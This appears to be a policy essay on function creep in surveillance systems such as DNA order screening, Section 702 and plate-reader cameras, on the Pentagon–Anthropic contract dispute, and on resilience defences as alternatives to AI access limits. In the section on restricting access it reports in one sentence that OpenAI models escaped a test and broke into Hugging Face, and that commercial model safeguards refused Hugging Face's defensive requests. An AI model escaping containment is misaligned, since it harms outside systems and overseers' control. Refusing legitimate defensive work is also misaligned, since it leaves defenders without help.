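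Even with cryptography, someone would still have to decide what goes on the secret part. How much this matters depends on what the system replaces. By October 2027, NSTM-6 will require screening of DNA orders for federally funded life scientists, whether or not the screener can read them. Blinding those orders reduces what the screener learns without increasing the number of orders it checks. The objection is strongest if governments use the promise of privacy to justify screening purchases that nobody checks today.

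## Keeping a monitoring system to its purpose

Cryptography can hide a DNA order from a screener, but it can't stop an official from adding a patented gene to the list of dangerous sequences. That would be function creep, the use of a monitoring system for purposes other than the one that justified it. The new purpose may be good, such as finding a missing child, and a legislature may have approved it. But the people who accepted the system for its first purpose may never have had a chance to object to the second.

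### Why systems drift

Collecting the data is usually the expensive part of monitoring. A government that wanted a new register of amateur chemists would have to find money and staff and defend the plan in public, but an official can search an existing register in minutes. New governments and emergencies change what officials want to look for. Under NSTM-6, a supplier that records a DNA order in late 2027 must keep the record until at least late 2035, a period that includes two presidential elections. The customer can't know who will control the police by then or what the public will fear.

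AI makes searching and combining records much cheaper. To combine one person's purchases from ten sellers, a detective has to read ten kinds of file, match misspelt names and work out what each product is for. If this takes two hours at $50 an hour, doing it for a million people would cost $100 million, so the police would do it only for suspects. If an AI model did the same work for ten cents a person, covering all million people would cost $100,000. Officials could also ask vaguer questions, such as which customers seem hostile to the government, and the model would produce names even if the records could not support an answer.

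### Three systems that drifted

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law behind PRISM, let intelligence agencies make US communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The agencies also received messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and CyberScoop explains that officials could search the collection using Americans' personal details. According to *The Washington Post*, a surveillance court opinion released in 2023 showed that the FBI had made more than 278,000 improper searches. FBI staff had looked up 133 people arrested during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and one search covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Justice Department found that only eight of the donors' entries had a sufficient link to foreign influence.

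Flock Safety sells American police forces cameras that record passing number plates, and lets forces search each other's cameras. Towns mostly bought them to solve local crimes. In 2025 the news outlet 404 Media obtained logs showing more than 4,000 searches by local and state police, made for federal officers or apparently for immigration purposes. That May, a sheriff's officer in Texas searched over 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but documents that emerged later showed his office had opened a death investigation into the fetus. Illinois had already banned the use of its number-plate data for immigration and abortion cases, but a state audit found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data.

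Singapore's TraceTogether programme recorded which phones had been near each other so that health officials could trace COVID-19 infections. Ministers had assured the public that the data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when more than four million people were using the programme, the government told parliament that the police could obtain the data under the ordinary criminal procedure code and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police access to seven kinds of serious crime. Investigating a murder is a good reason to want evidence, but this use went beyond what the government had promised when it persuaded people to join.

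These cases can't show how often systems drift, because journalists and auditors have little reason to write about a database that nobody misused.

### A gun check that mostly kept to its purpose

Since 1998, licensed gun dealers in the United States have had to use the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System to check whether a customer may legally buy a gun. If the customer passes, the FBI must destroy their identifying details within 24 hours, and federal law forbids the government to use the system to build a register of gun owners. Customers who fail can ask for the reason and appeal.

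Even after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the FBI wanted to find out whether people it had detained had bought guns, the Justice Department decided that the law didn't allow it to search the system's records for this. But in 2016 GAO found that the federal firearms agency, ATF, had not always followed the restrictions on gun records in two of the four data systems GAO examined.

The short deletion period leaves officials little data to reuse, and Congress banned a specific use in advance. Politics probably matters as much as either rule, because gun owners are numerous and well organised and would punish a politician who weakened the protection. Biologists who order DNA have no comparable influence, so a similar law for them might be easier to weaken.

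Deleting records also makes mistakes harder to correct. In a 2002 report, GAO examined six months in which the FBI still kept gun background check records for up to 90 days. The FBI had used them to start 235 attempts to recover guns from people who should have failed the check, and it could not have started 228 of them if it had destroyed the records the next day.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

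In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to restrict government surveillance by contract. The US Department of Defense had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in autumn 2025 it demanded that the company permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

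Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal. If so, the restriction would not have interfered with its plans. But the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide which uses to allow. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the department's business, but that keeping control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about a tool that missions depend on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that current statutes do not address this change.

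Purchase records illustrate his point. The police generally need no warrant for a shop's business records under *Miller*, and agencies can buy much other personal data from brokers. Using AI to combine millions of such records might therefore be lawful, even though many people would call the result mass surveillance. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) described how much data the department and other agencies already collect.

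On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used two laws to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a firm from defence contracts because of dangers such as sabotage. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might stop working during a military operation.

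On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as still open in November. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

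Even a complete victory for Anthropic would provide little protection against surveillance. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce the restriction technically or see how the department was using Claude. The department can also choose another supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. According to MeriTalk, the department had completed about two thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology by June. A company's refusal can delay a government and alert the public, but a limit must be in a statute to outlast the contract.

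### Limits on the list, the use and the records

A statute can first control who may add entries to a monitoring system's list. For a DNA screen, it could require several independent bodies to approve each new sequence and confine the list to organisms and toxins that could cause mass harm. This would prevent an official from quietly adding a disputed crop. The US no-fly list, which officials control themselves, grew from fewer than 20 names on 11 September 2001 to about 81,000 by 2016. Much of that growth may have been justified, since the original list included none of the 19 hijackers, but outsiders can't judge because the names and much of the evidence are secret. There is little direct evidence that independent approval works, though the EU has at least kept additions to its list of restricted explosives precursors public by requiring new legislation for each one.

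Limits on use restrict who may search the records and why. In Singapore the assurance failed because an older law overrode it, and in Illinois the legal ban failed because the company's software still allowed access. Limits seem to work better when the software supports them. The FBI's system included Section 702 data in searches by default until the bureau changed it to require staff to opt in. According to official figures, searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in the year to November 2022 to 5,518 two years later. Training and approval rules also changed in that period, so the drop can't be credited to the software alone. Representative Jamie Raskin has also questioned whether the FBI knows how many searches it runs, according to California Insider.

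Deletion dates protect people from uses nobody has thought of yet, because a future government can't search a record that no longer exists. They fail if an agency ignores them or keeps a copy elsewhere. The US government still held personal details from its chemical facility programme after the programme lapsed, and hackers may have seen them six months later. The gun checks provide the best evidence of both the benefits and the drawbacks of deletion. A law on DNA orders could reduce the drawbacks by requiring early deletion only for unflagged orders.

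An expiry date makes legislators decide again whether to keep the system, and gives critics a chance to bargain. According to CyberScoop, supporters of the 2024 law that renewed Section 702 point to 56 changes it made in response to earlier abuses. In 2015, the approaching expiry of the law behind the NSA's telephone records programme helped push Congress to end bulk collection.

The latest expiry had less effect. Congress extended Section 702 for 10 days and then for 45, the second time by 261 votes to 111 in the House, before letting the law lapse on 12 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that surveillance continued because a court had approved another year of it in March, and the law lets such approvals stay in force until they expire. Without a new law, the government will generally need a separate court order for each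 target once that approval ends. Two senators had already asked the Secretary of State to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap.

Legislators had little reason to hurry because the surveillance was still running. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found no urgency a month after the lapse. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, describes a push in November to renew the law before newly elected members took their seats. By 18 November Congress had not decided whether to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Attaching it would make it harder for members to vote against the surveillance alone.

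An expiry date in a law can end a useful system by accident. The US chemical facility programme lapsed because one senator objected to renewing it, although almost the whole House wanted to keep it. A DNA screening law could avoid this by letting the duty to screen continue while the records, and the power to store and search them, expire.

### Audits, appeals and penalties

Audits can reveal misuse that the people affected would never notice. Justice Department reviewers found many of the FBI's improper searches, and the Flock searches became known partly because officers had to enter a reason that journalists could later read. According to California Insider, a 2025 report by the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had improved its compliance but that oversight was still "critical". AI could make audits more thorough, since a model could read every entry in a search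 log, while an inspector can read only a sample.

An audit can fail if officers enter vague reasons such as "investigation", if some searches are never logged, or if the auditor loses its independence. In January 2025, President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose report had helped to end the telephone records programme. This left the board without the quorum it needs for much of its work. An auditor whose members serve fixed terms and answer to a legislature would be harder to disable.

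Notifying people and letting them appeal helps those the system has wrongly refused and exposes errors in the list. In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form incorrectly and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the no-fly list. Police detained her at San Francisco airport two months later. The mistake became clear only at a trial nine years later, because the government had refused to tell her whether she was on the list. In 2014 a federal judge in another case ruled the government's appeal procedure unconstitutional because it gave listed travellers no reasons. The government then began telling US citizens whether they were on the list.

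Telling an attacker about a police report could ruin an investigation, so a DNA law might treat notice of a refused order separately from notice of a police report. The supplier would explain a refusal immediately, and the police would disclose a report after 90 days unless a judge allowed a delay. The biologist at the community laboratory could then correct a mistake before his project collapsed, and most customers would eventually learn what the police had on file. A clever attacker might still learn something from the supplier's explanation.

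Penalties mainly deter people who know they are breaking the rules and expect to be caught. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told the Senate about 12 cases of deliberate misuse since 2003, some involving staff who had looked up romantic partners. Several of the staff responsible left before the agency could discipline them. Penalties do less to prevent mistakes, and the FBI attributed many of its improper searches to staff misunderstanding the rules. Penalties can also be one-sided. Under NSTM-6 a university can lose its funding if a scientist buys from the wrong supplier, so a balanced law would also punish an official who searched the suppliers' records for an unrelated purpose.

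### Checking a list that nobody may publish

Most of these safeguards work better if the public can see what a system looks for. But the people who maintain a DNA screening list want to keep new hazards secret, and that secrecy makes it easier to hide an improper entry on the list.

The same conflict affected Section 702. In March 2026 the surveillance court issued a classified opinion, which Congress received while debating renewal. Senator Ron Wyden agreed to the 45-day extension only after two colleagues promised to press for the opinion's release, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the court's order was public ten days after the law lapsed. Voters therefore could not read the court's latest findings while their representatives were deciding whether to keep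 the power.

Auditors with security clearance, including some from scientific bodies outside the government, could read the secret part of a DNA list. They would have to examine every new entry to catch deliberate abuse. If an official had added one improper entry to a secret list of 10,000, a random sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including it. Sampling can still measure carelessness. If auditors find nothing wrong in the 300, probably fewer than 1% of all the secret entries are improper, but that could still mean almost 100.

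The auditors would also need to know that they were reading the real list. Whenever the curators changed it, they could publish a fingerprint of the whole list, calculated with a secret random number so that outsiders could not test guesses. The auditors would later receive the list and the number, recalculate the fingerprint and compare the two. If the curators had removed an embarrassing entry before the inspection, the fingerprints would differ. This would show only that the list is genuine, so experts would still have to judge whether each entry belongs on it.

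Each hidden entry could also become public after three years unless reviewers agreed it was still too dangerous to release. This rule would discourage officials from adding entries they could not later defend.

Finally, auditors would have to compare the list with the reports that reach the police, because customers would not know if the system reported a sequence but let the order go through.

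## Protection that needs no record of individuals

Cleaner air and repaired software protect people without recording who they are, so they need few of the safeguards against misuse that purchase records need, such as auditors, deletion dates and appeals. Several writers want governments to put most of their effort into defences like these and less into controlling who can use powerful AI.

### The case for adapting

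Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to what they call nonproliferation. The word comes from nuclear arms control, and they use it for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or a ban on open-weight models. Their argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) has four main premises:

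1. Whether a request to an AI model is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks.
2. Knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so limits on access require ever harsher enforcement.
3. If society relies on those limits, one leaked model can defeat them.
4. Defences at later steps of an attack work whichever model the attacker used.

They conclude that the main defences belong at the later steps and that governments should reject nonproliferation.

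Phishing, in which a thief writes emails that trick people into revealing passwords, illustrates what Bernardi and colleagues mean by adaptation. An AI model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's. An email filter, or a browser that blocks fake websites, can still stop the theft. But the filter has to process everybody's messages, so a defence at a later step can still involve personal data. Limits on access to a model would fail if the model leaked, but they may have done some good before then. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to supplement such limits.

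Narayanan and Kapoor also think a state should not restrict people on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they doubt that anyone can put a well-founded probability on an AI catastrophe. Vaccine funding would be useful even if the worst predictions were wrong. A supporter of restrictions can answer that the people who would die in an epidemic have not agreed to that risk either.

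In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that AI may soon make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people will attempt them. She also holds, as do Bernardi and colleagues, that any given AI ability quickly becomes cheap to reproduce, so keeping it from terrorists for good would mean policing more and more people. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by inspecting a few large facilities and end up inspecting anyone who owned enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

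Toner concludes that governments should use the delay before an ability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare defences. They can lengthen it by delaying open releases or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. If evaluators see an ability coming three months before it appears, and open models match it six months afterwards, defenders have nine months to prepare. She therefore supports short-term limits on access and opposes only making them permanent.

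Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more concerned with power. In *d/acc* (2025), he starts from the premise that free societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easier, he argues, people either suffer catastrophes or accept a protector who may rule them permanently and is often a source of danger too. He concludes that people should speed up technologies that favour defence without giving more power to a central authority.

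Buterin was especially persuaded by the objection that powerful AI may arrive before anyone has built these defences. His preferred answer is to make people, especially the users of AI, legally liable for harm, partly because this puts less pressure on companies to check identities and watch customers. If that were not enough, he would accept a pause switch. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies all signed an approval every week, which would let the world cut its computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. One set of signatures would cover every chip, so the bodies would not need to know who was using which. This protects privacy better than identity checks, but any one of the three bodies could halt every customer's work.

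### Slowing an epidemic without a list of patients

The reproduction number is the average number of people each patient infects, and an outbreak shrinks when it falls below 1. Suppose the number starts at 3. If cleaner indoor air prevents 40% of infections and masks prevent half of the rest, it falls to 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the outbreak dies out even if nobody records who met whom. For a germ that starts at 10, the same measures leave the number at 3, and the outbreak continues.

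Air filters, ventilation and masks are ordinary products, so the main obstacle is paying for them and maintaining them. If cleaner air cost $200 a year per classroom, a country with a million classrooms would pay $200 million a year, and would also have less flu. None of these measures needs personal data, but that could change if people carried the pocket air testers that Buterin imagines, which could detect a virus in a single breath and share the result. He would protect the shared data with cryptography. Compulsory measures can also restrict freedom without collecting any data. Buterin blames forced distancing and vaccine mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic for a political backlash that may last decades.

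Wastewater sampling gives earlier warning, because infected people shed traces of a germ into the sewers whether or not they see a doctor. If cases double every four days, a warning 12 days earlier means acting when there are one eighth as many cases. Many cities began sampling during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a report by Harvard's Belfer Center on biological threats, recommends that US law set standards for coverage and speed and provide dedicated funding over several years to meet them. It also recommends sequencing the genetic material in samples without looking for a particular germ, which could reveal an engineered germ that isn't on any list.

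A wastewater sample from a treatment plant that serves 100,000 people reveals almost nothing about any one of them. A sample from a house, a small clinic or a hostel with 20 residents may reveal that somebody there is ill or takes drugs, which the police might find useful. Broad sequencing can also pick up human DNA. A law could set a minimum number of people per sample, require laboratories to delete human sequences and forbid the police to use the results.

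Vaccines protect people directly but arrive late. Scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, yet US regulators first authorised one about 11 months later, after trials. The Belfer Center proposes prototype vaccines for the most threatening families of viruses, and contracts that would let major hospitals start trials immediately. Such preparation is probably the most expensive of the biological defences, since governments would pay for research and factories that they might never need. It creates medical records of trial volunteers and patients, but no records of people who buy laboratory supplies.

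Even a very fast vaccine depends on the simpler measures. If one case doubled every four days for 100 days, there would be about 33 million cases when the vaccine arrived. If masks and cleaner air slowed the doubling time to 20 days, there would be 32.

### Repairing software and hardening networks

Repairing software doesn't require customer records either, but it has to be fast. Anthropic created an adaptation buffer by limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. According to Just Security, at least one group soon gained access to the model without permission through one of Anthropic's suppliers.

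Defenders found flaws much faster than they fixed them. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that by 22 May Anthropic had confirmed 1,587 serious flaws in open-source software and reported an estimated 530 to the maintainers, who had repaired 75. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. VulnCheck, which sells security data, counted 37,966 findings by November in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), of which 7,349 were public and 217 were marked as fixed. At that average pace, repairing the public ones would take almost 20 years. The danger is smaller than the backlog suggests, because VulnCheck knew of only two flaws from the Glasswing programme that attackers had used, but someone still has to work out which flaws matter.

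Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to open-source groups, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Software users also bear some of the burden. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) notes that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install repairs. It adds that a run of outages in November at Microsoft, Apple and the US aviation regulator suggests that hurried updates are breaking things.

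According to Anthropic, the software industry usually waits about 45 days after a fix appears before publishing the details of a flaw, so that users have time to update. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully repair flaws that attackers are known to use has risen from 32 to 43 days, while attackers on average start using a flaw less than a day after it becomes public. Waiting doesn't help if an AI model can work out the flaw from the fix, as the attacks on Firefox showed.

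Divided networks and offline backups limit the damage from an attack even when nobody knew about the flaw it exploited. Large companies already use them, but schools, hospitals and local utilities often lack the staff to do so. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* therefore recommends free tools, money and technical help for water systems and electric utilities. These measures need little personal data, although an organisation that watches its network for intruders also records what its employees do there.

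Restricting access to AI can hinder defensive work. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests, so it had to use GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* criticises Washington and the industry for pouring resources into restricting access while underfunding long-term defence. A vetted-access programme that had approved Hugging Face in advance might have avoided these refusals, but it would have added another identity check.

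### Attacks that outrun the defence

Defences may not be ready in time. Open models trail the leading ones by only a few months, but replacing the ventilation in a country's schools or the old computers in its water plants would take years. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies urged company boards to act within months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads their warning to mean that governments can no longer confine these abilities to well-meaning users. If he is right, permanent restriction is unrealistic, but the buffer is also very short. Toner says she doesn't like society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years.

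A defence against one weapon may do nothing against another. Air filters don't stop a germ that spreads through food, a vaccine for one virus may not work against its relatives, and a software update fixes only flaws that someone has already found. General measures such as masks and backups protect against more kinds of attack, but attackers can still choose a method that defenders have neglected.

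Early warning and vaccines also come too late for the first victims. A DNA synthesis firm that refuses a dangerous order protects everyone, including the people who would have fallen ill before sewage sampling detected the outbreak. If an attack could kill a billion people, halving the deaths is not an adequate substitute for preventing it.

Advocates of resilience can reply that purchase controls also take years. US policy on DNA screening will have taken 17 years to go from voluntary guidance to binding rules in full effect. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs laws, money and cooperation from many bodies, which the US government has handled badly. They suspect that restrictions look attractive because a president can restrict an AI company with a single order.

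### Advocates of resilience who accept screening

Most of these writers oppose restrictions on AI models, and several support checks on materials. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that biological risks are best addressed at the "procurement and screening stages", and their later essay calls for better screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking of access to dangerous materials. Toner's list of defences includes DNA screening. The Belfer Center would make checks on DNA customers mandatory and add know-your-customer rules for benchtop synthesizers. Bernardi and colleagues count limiting an attacker's access to key resources as a form of adaptation.

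The position is consistent, because materials are easier to control than files, but it leaves open how much information the seller should collect. Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features that make a government measure "extraordinary" and in need of stronger justification: it acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. DNA screening has the first two, since it is meant to prevent attacks and burdens honest scientists. NSTM-6 arguably has some of the third, because the White House issued it without waiting for Congress, whereas S. 3741 would go through the normal process. By their own test, the checks they support need careful justification, though less than a ban on open models would.

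Resilience programmes can also create new records. The Belfer Center wants a national library of the signs that identify which laboratory engineered an organism, linked to police and intelligence databases. This would help investigators trace an attack, but it could wrongly implicate a laboratory whose methods someone had copied.

Others expect defence to need far more monitoring. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, which favours decentralised defence, accepts that detecting hostile biotechnology or nanotechnology would take "an unprecedented level of surveillance". It proposes encrypting sensor data and having separate monitors check one another, and urges readers to resist such surveillance if they can. *The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), an opinion piece from the conservative think tank AEI, argues for early warning systems instead of "omniscient surveillance".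 It notes that mass surveillance failed to prevent attacks from Boston to Paris, but those failures don't show how many other attacks surveillance stopped.

### Eight measures compared

| Measure | Protection | Personal data | People affected | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner indoor air and masks | Slow many airborne germs, including unknown ones | None | Everyone who shares the air | Easy |
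| Wastewater sampling | Earlier warning, useful only if somebody acts on it | Almost none for a city, possibly sensitive for one building | Everyone connected to the sewer | Easy, if laboratories delete human DNA |
| Faster vaccines | Strong against the target germ, but late | Ordinary medical records | Trial volunteers, then most of the population | Easy to cut, slow to rebuild |
| Software repair and divided networks | Close known flaws and contain break-ins | None for repairs, some staff activity on monitored networks | All users of the software | Users can often undo a faulty update |
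| DNA screening | Can stop a listed sequence, but nobody knows what share of malicious orders it catches | Identity, institution and the order itself | Mostly drug companies, universities and research firms | Checks can stop at once, but suppliers hold records for at least eight years |
| Chemical licences | Less supply to the public, without proof of fewer attacks | Identity, reason for purchase, criminal record | Mainly hobbyists, including those who give up | Licences expire within three years, but police reports may remain |
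| Know-your-customer rules for computing | May expose large training projects, but miss attackers who run downloaded models | Owners, directors and key staff | A few developers at a $50 million threshold, many more at a low one | Easy to raise the threshold, tempting to lower it |
| Bank-style reporting | Supports investigations but starts few of them | Identity, transactions and secret suspicion reports | Nearly every bank customer | Hard, since the US system has grown for over 50 years |

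Bank-style reporting does worst in this comparison. DNA screening is harder to judge, because it affects far fewer people than cleaner air does but requires much more of each person.

Stronger defences also make screening less valuable. In the earlier example of 10 million DNA orders a year, a screen with few and cheap false alarms broke even at about $1 billion of damage. The other two screens, one with more false alarms and one with costlier ones, broke even at about $6 billion. Suppose an epidemic today would do $20 billion of damage, which would justify any of the three. If cleaner air and faster vaccines cut the damage to $2 billion, only the first would still be worthwhile. Better defences would therefore weaken the case for burdensome checks long before they weakened the case for light ones. A screening law could allow for this by making its most intrusive parts, such as the requirement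 to keep records for eight years, expire on a fixed date unless legislators found that the other defences were still too weak.
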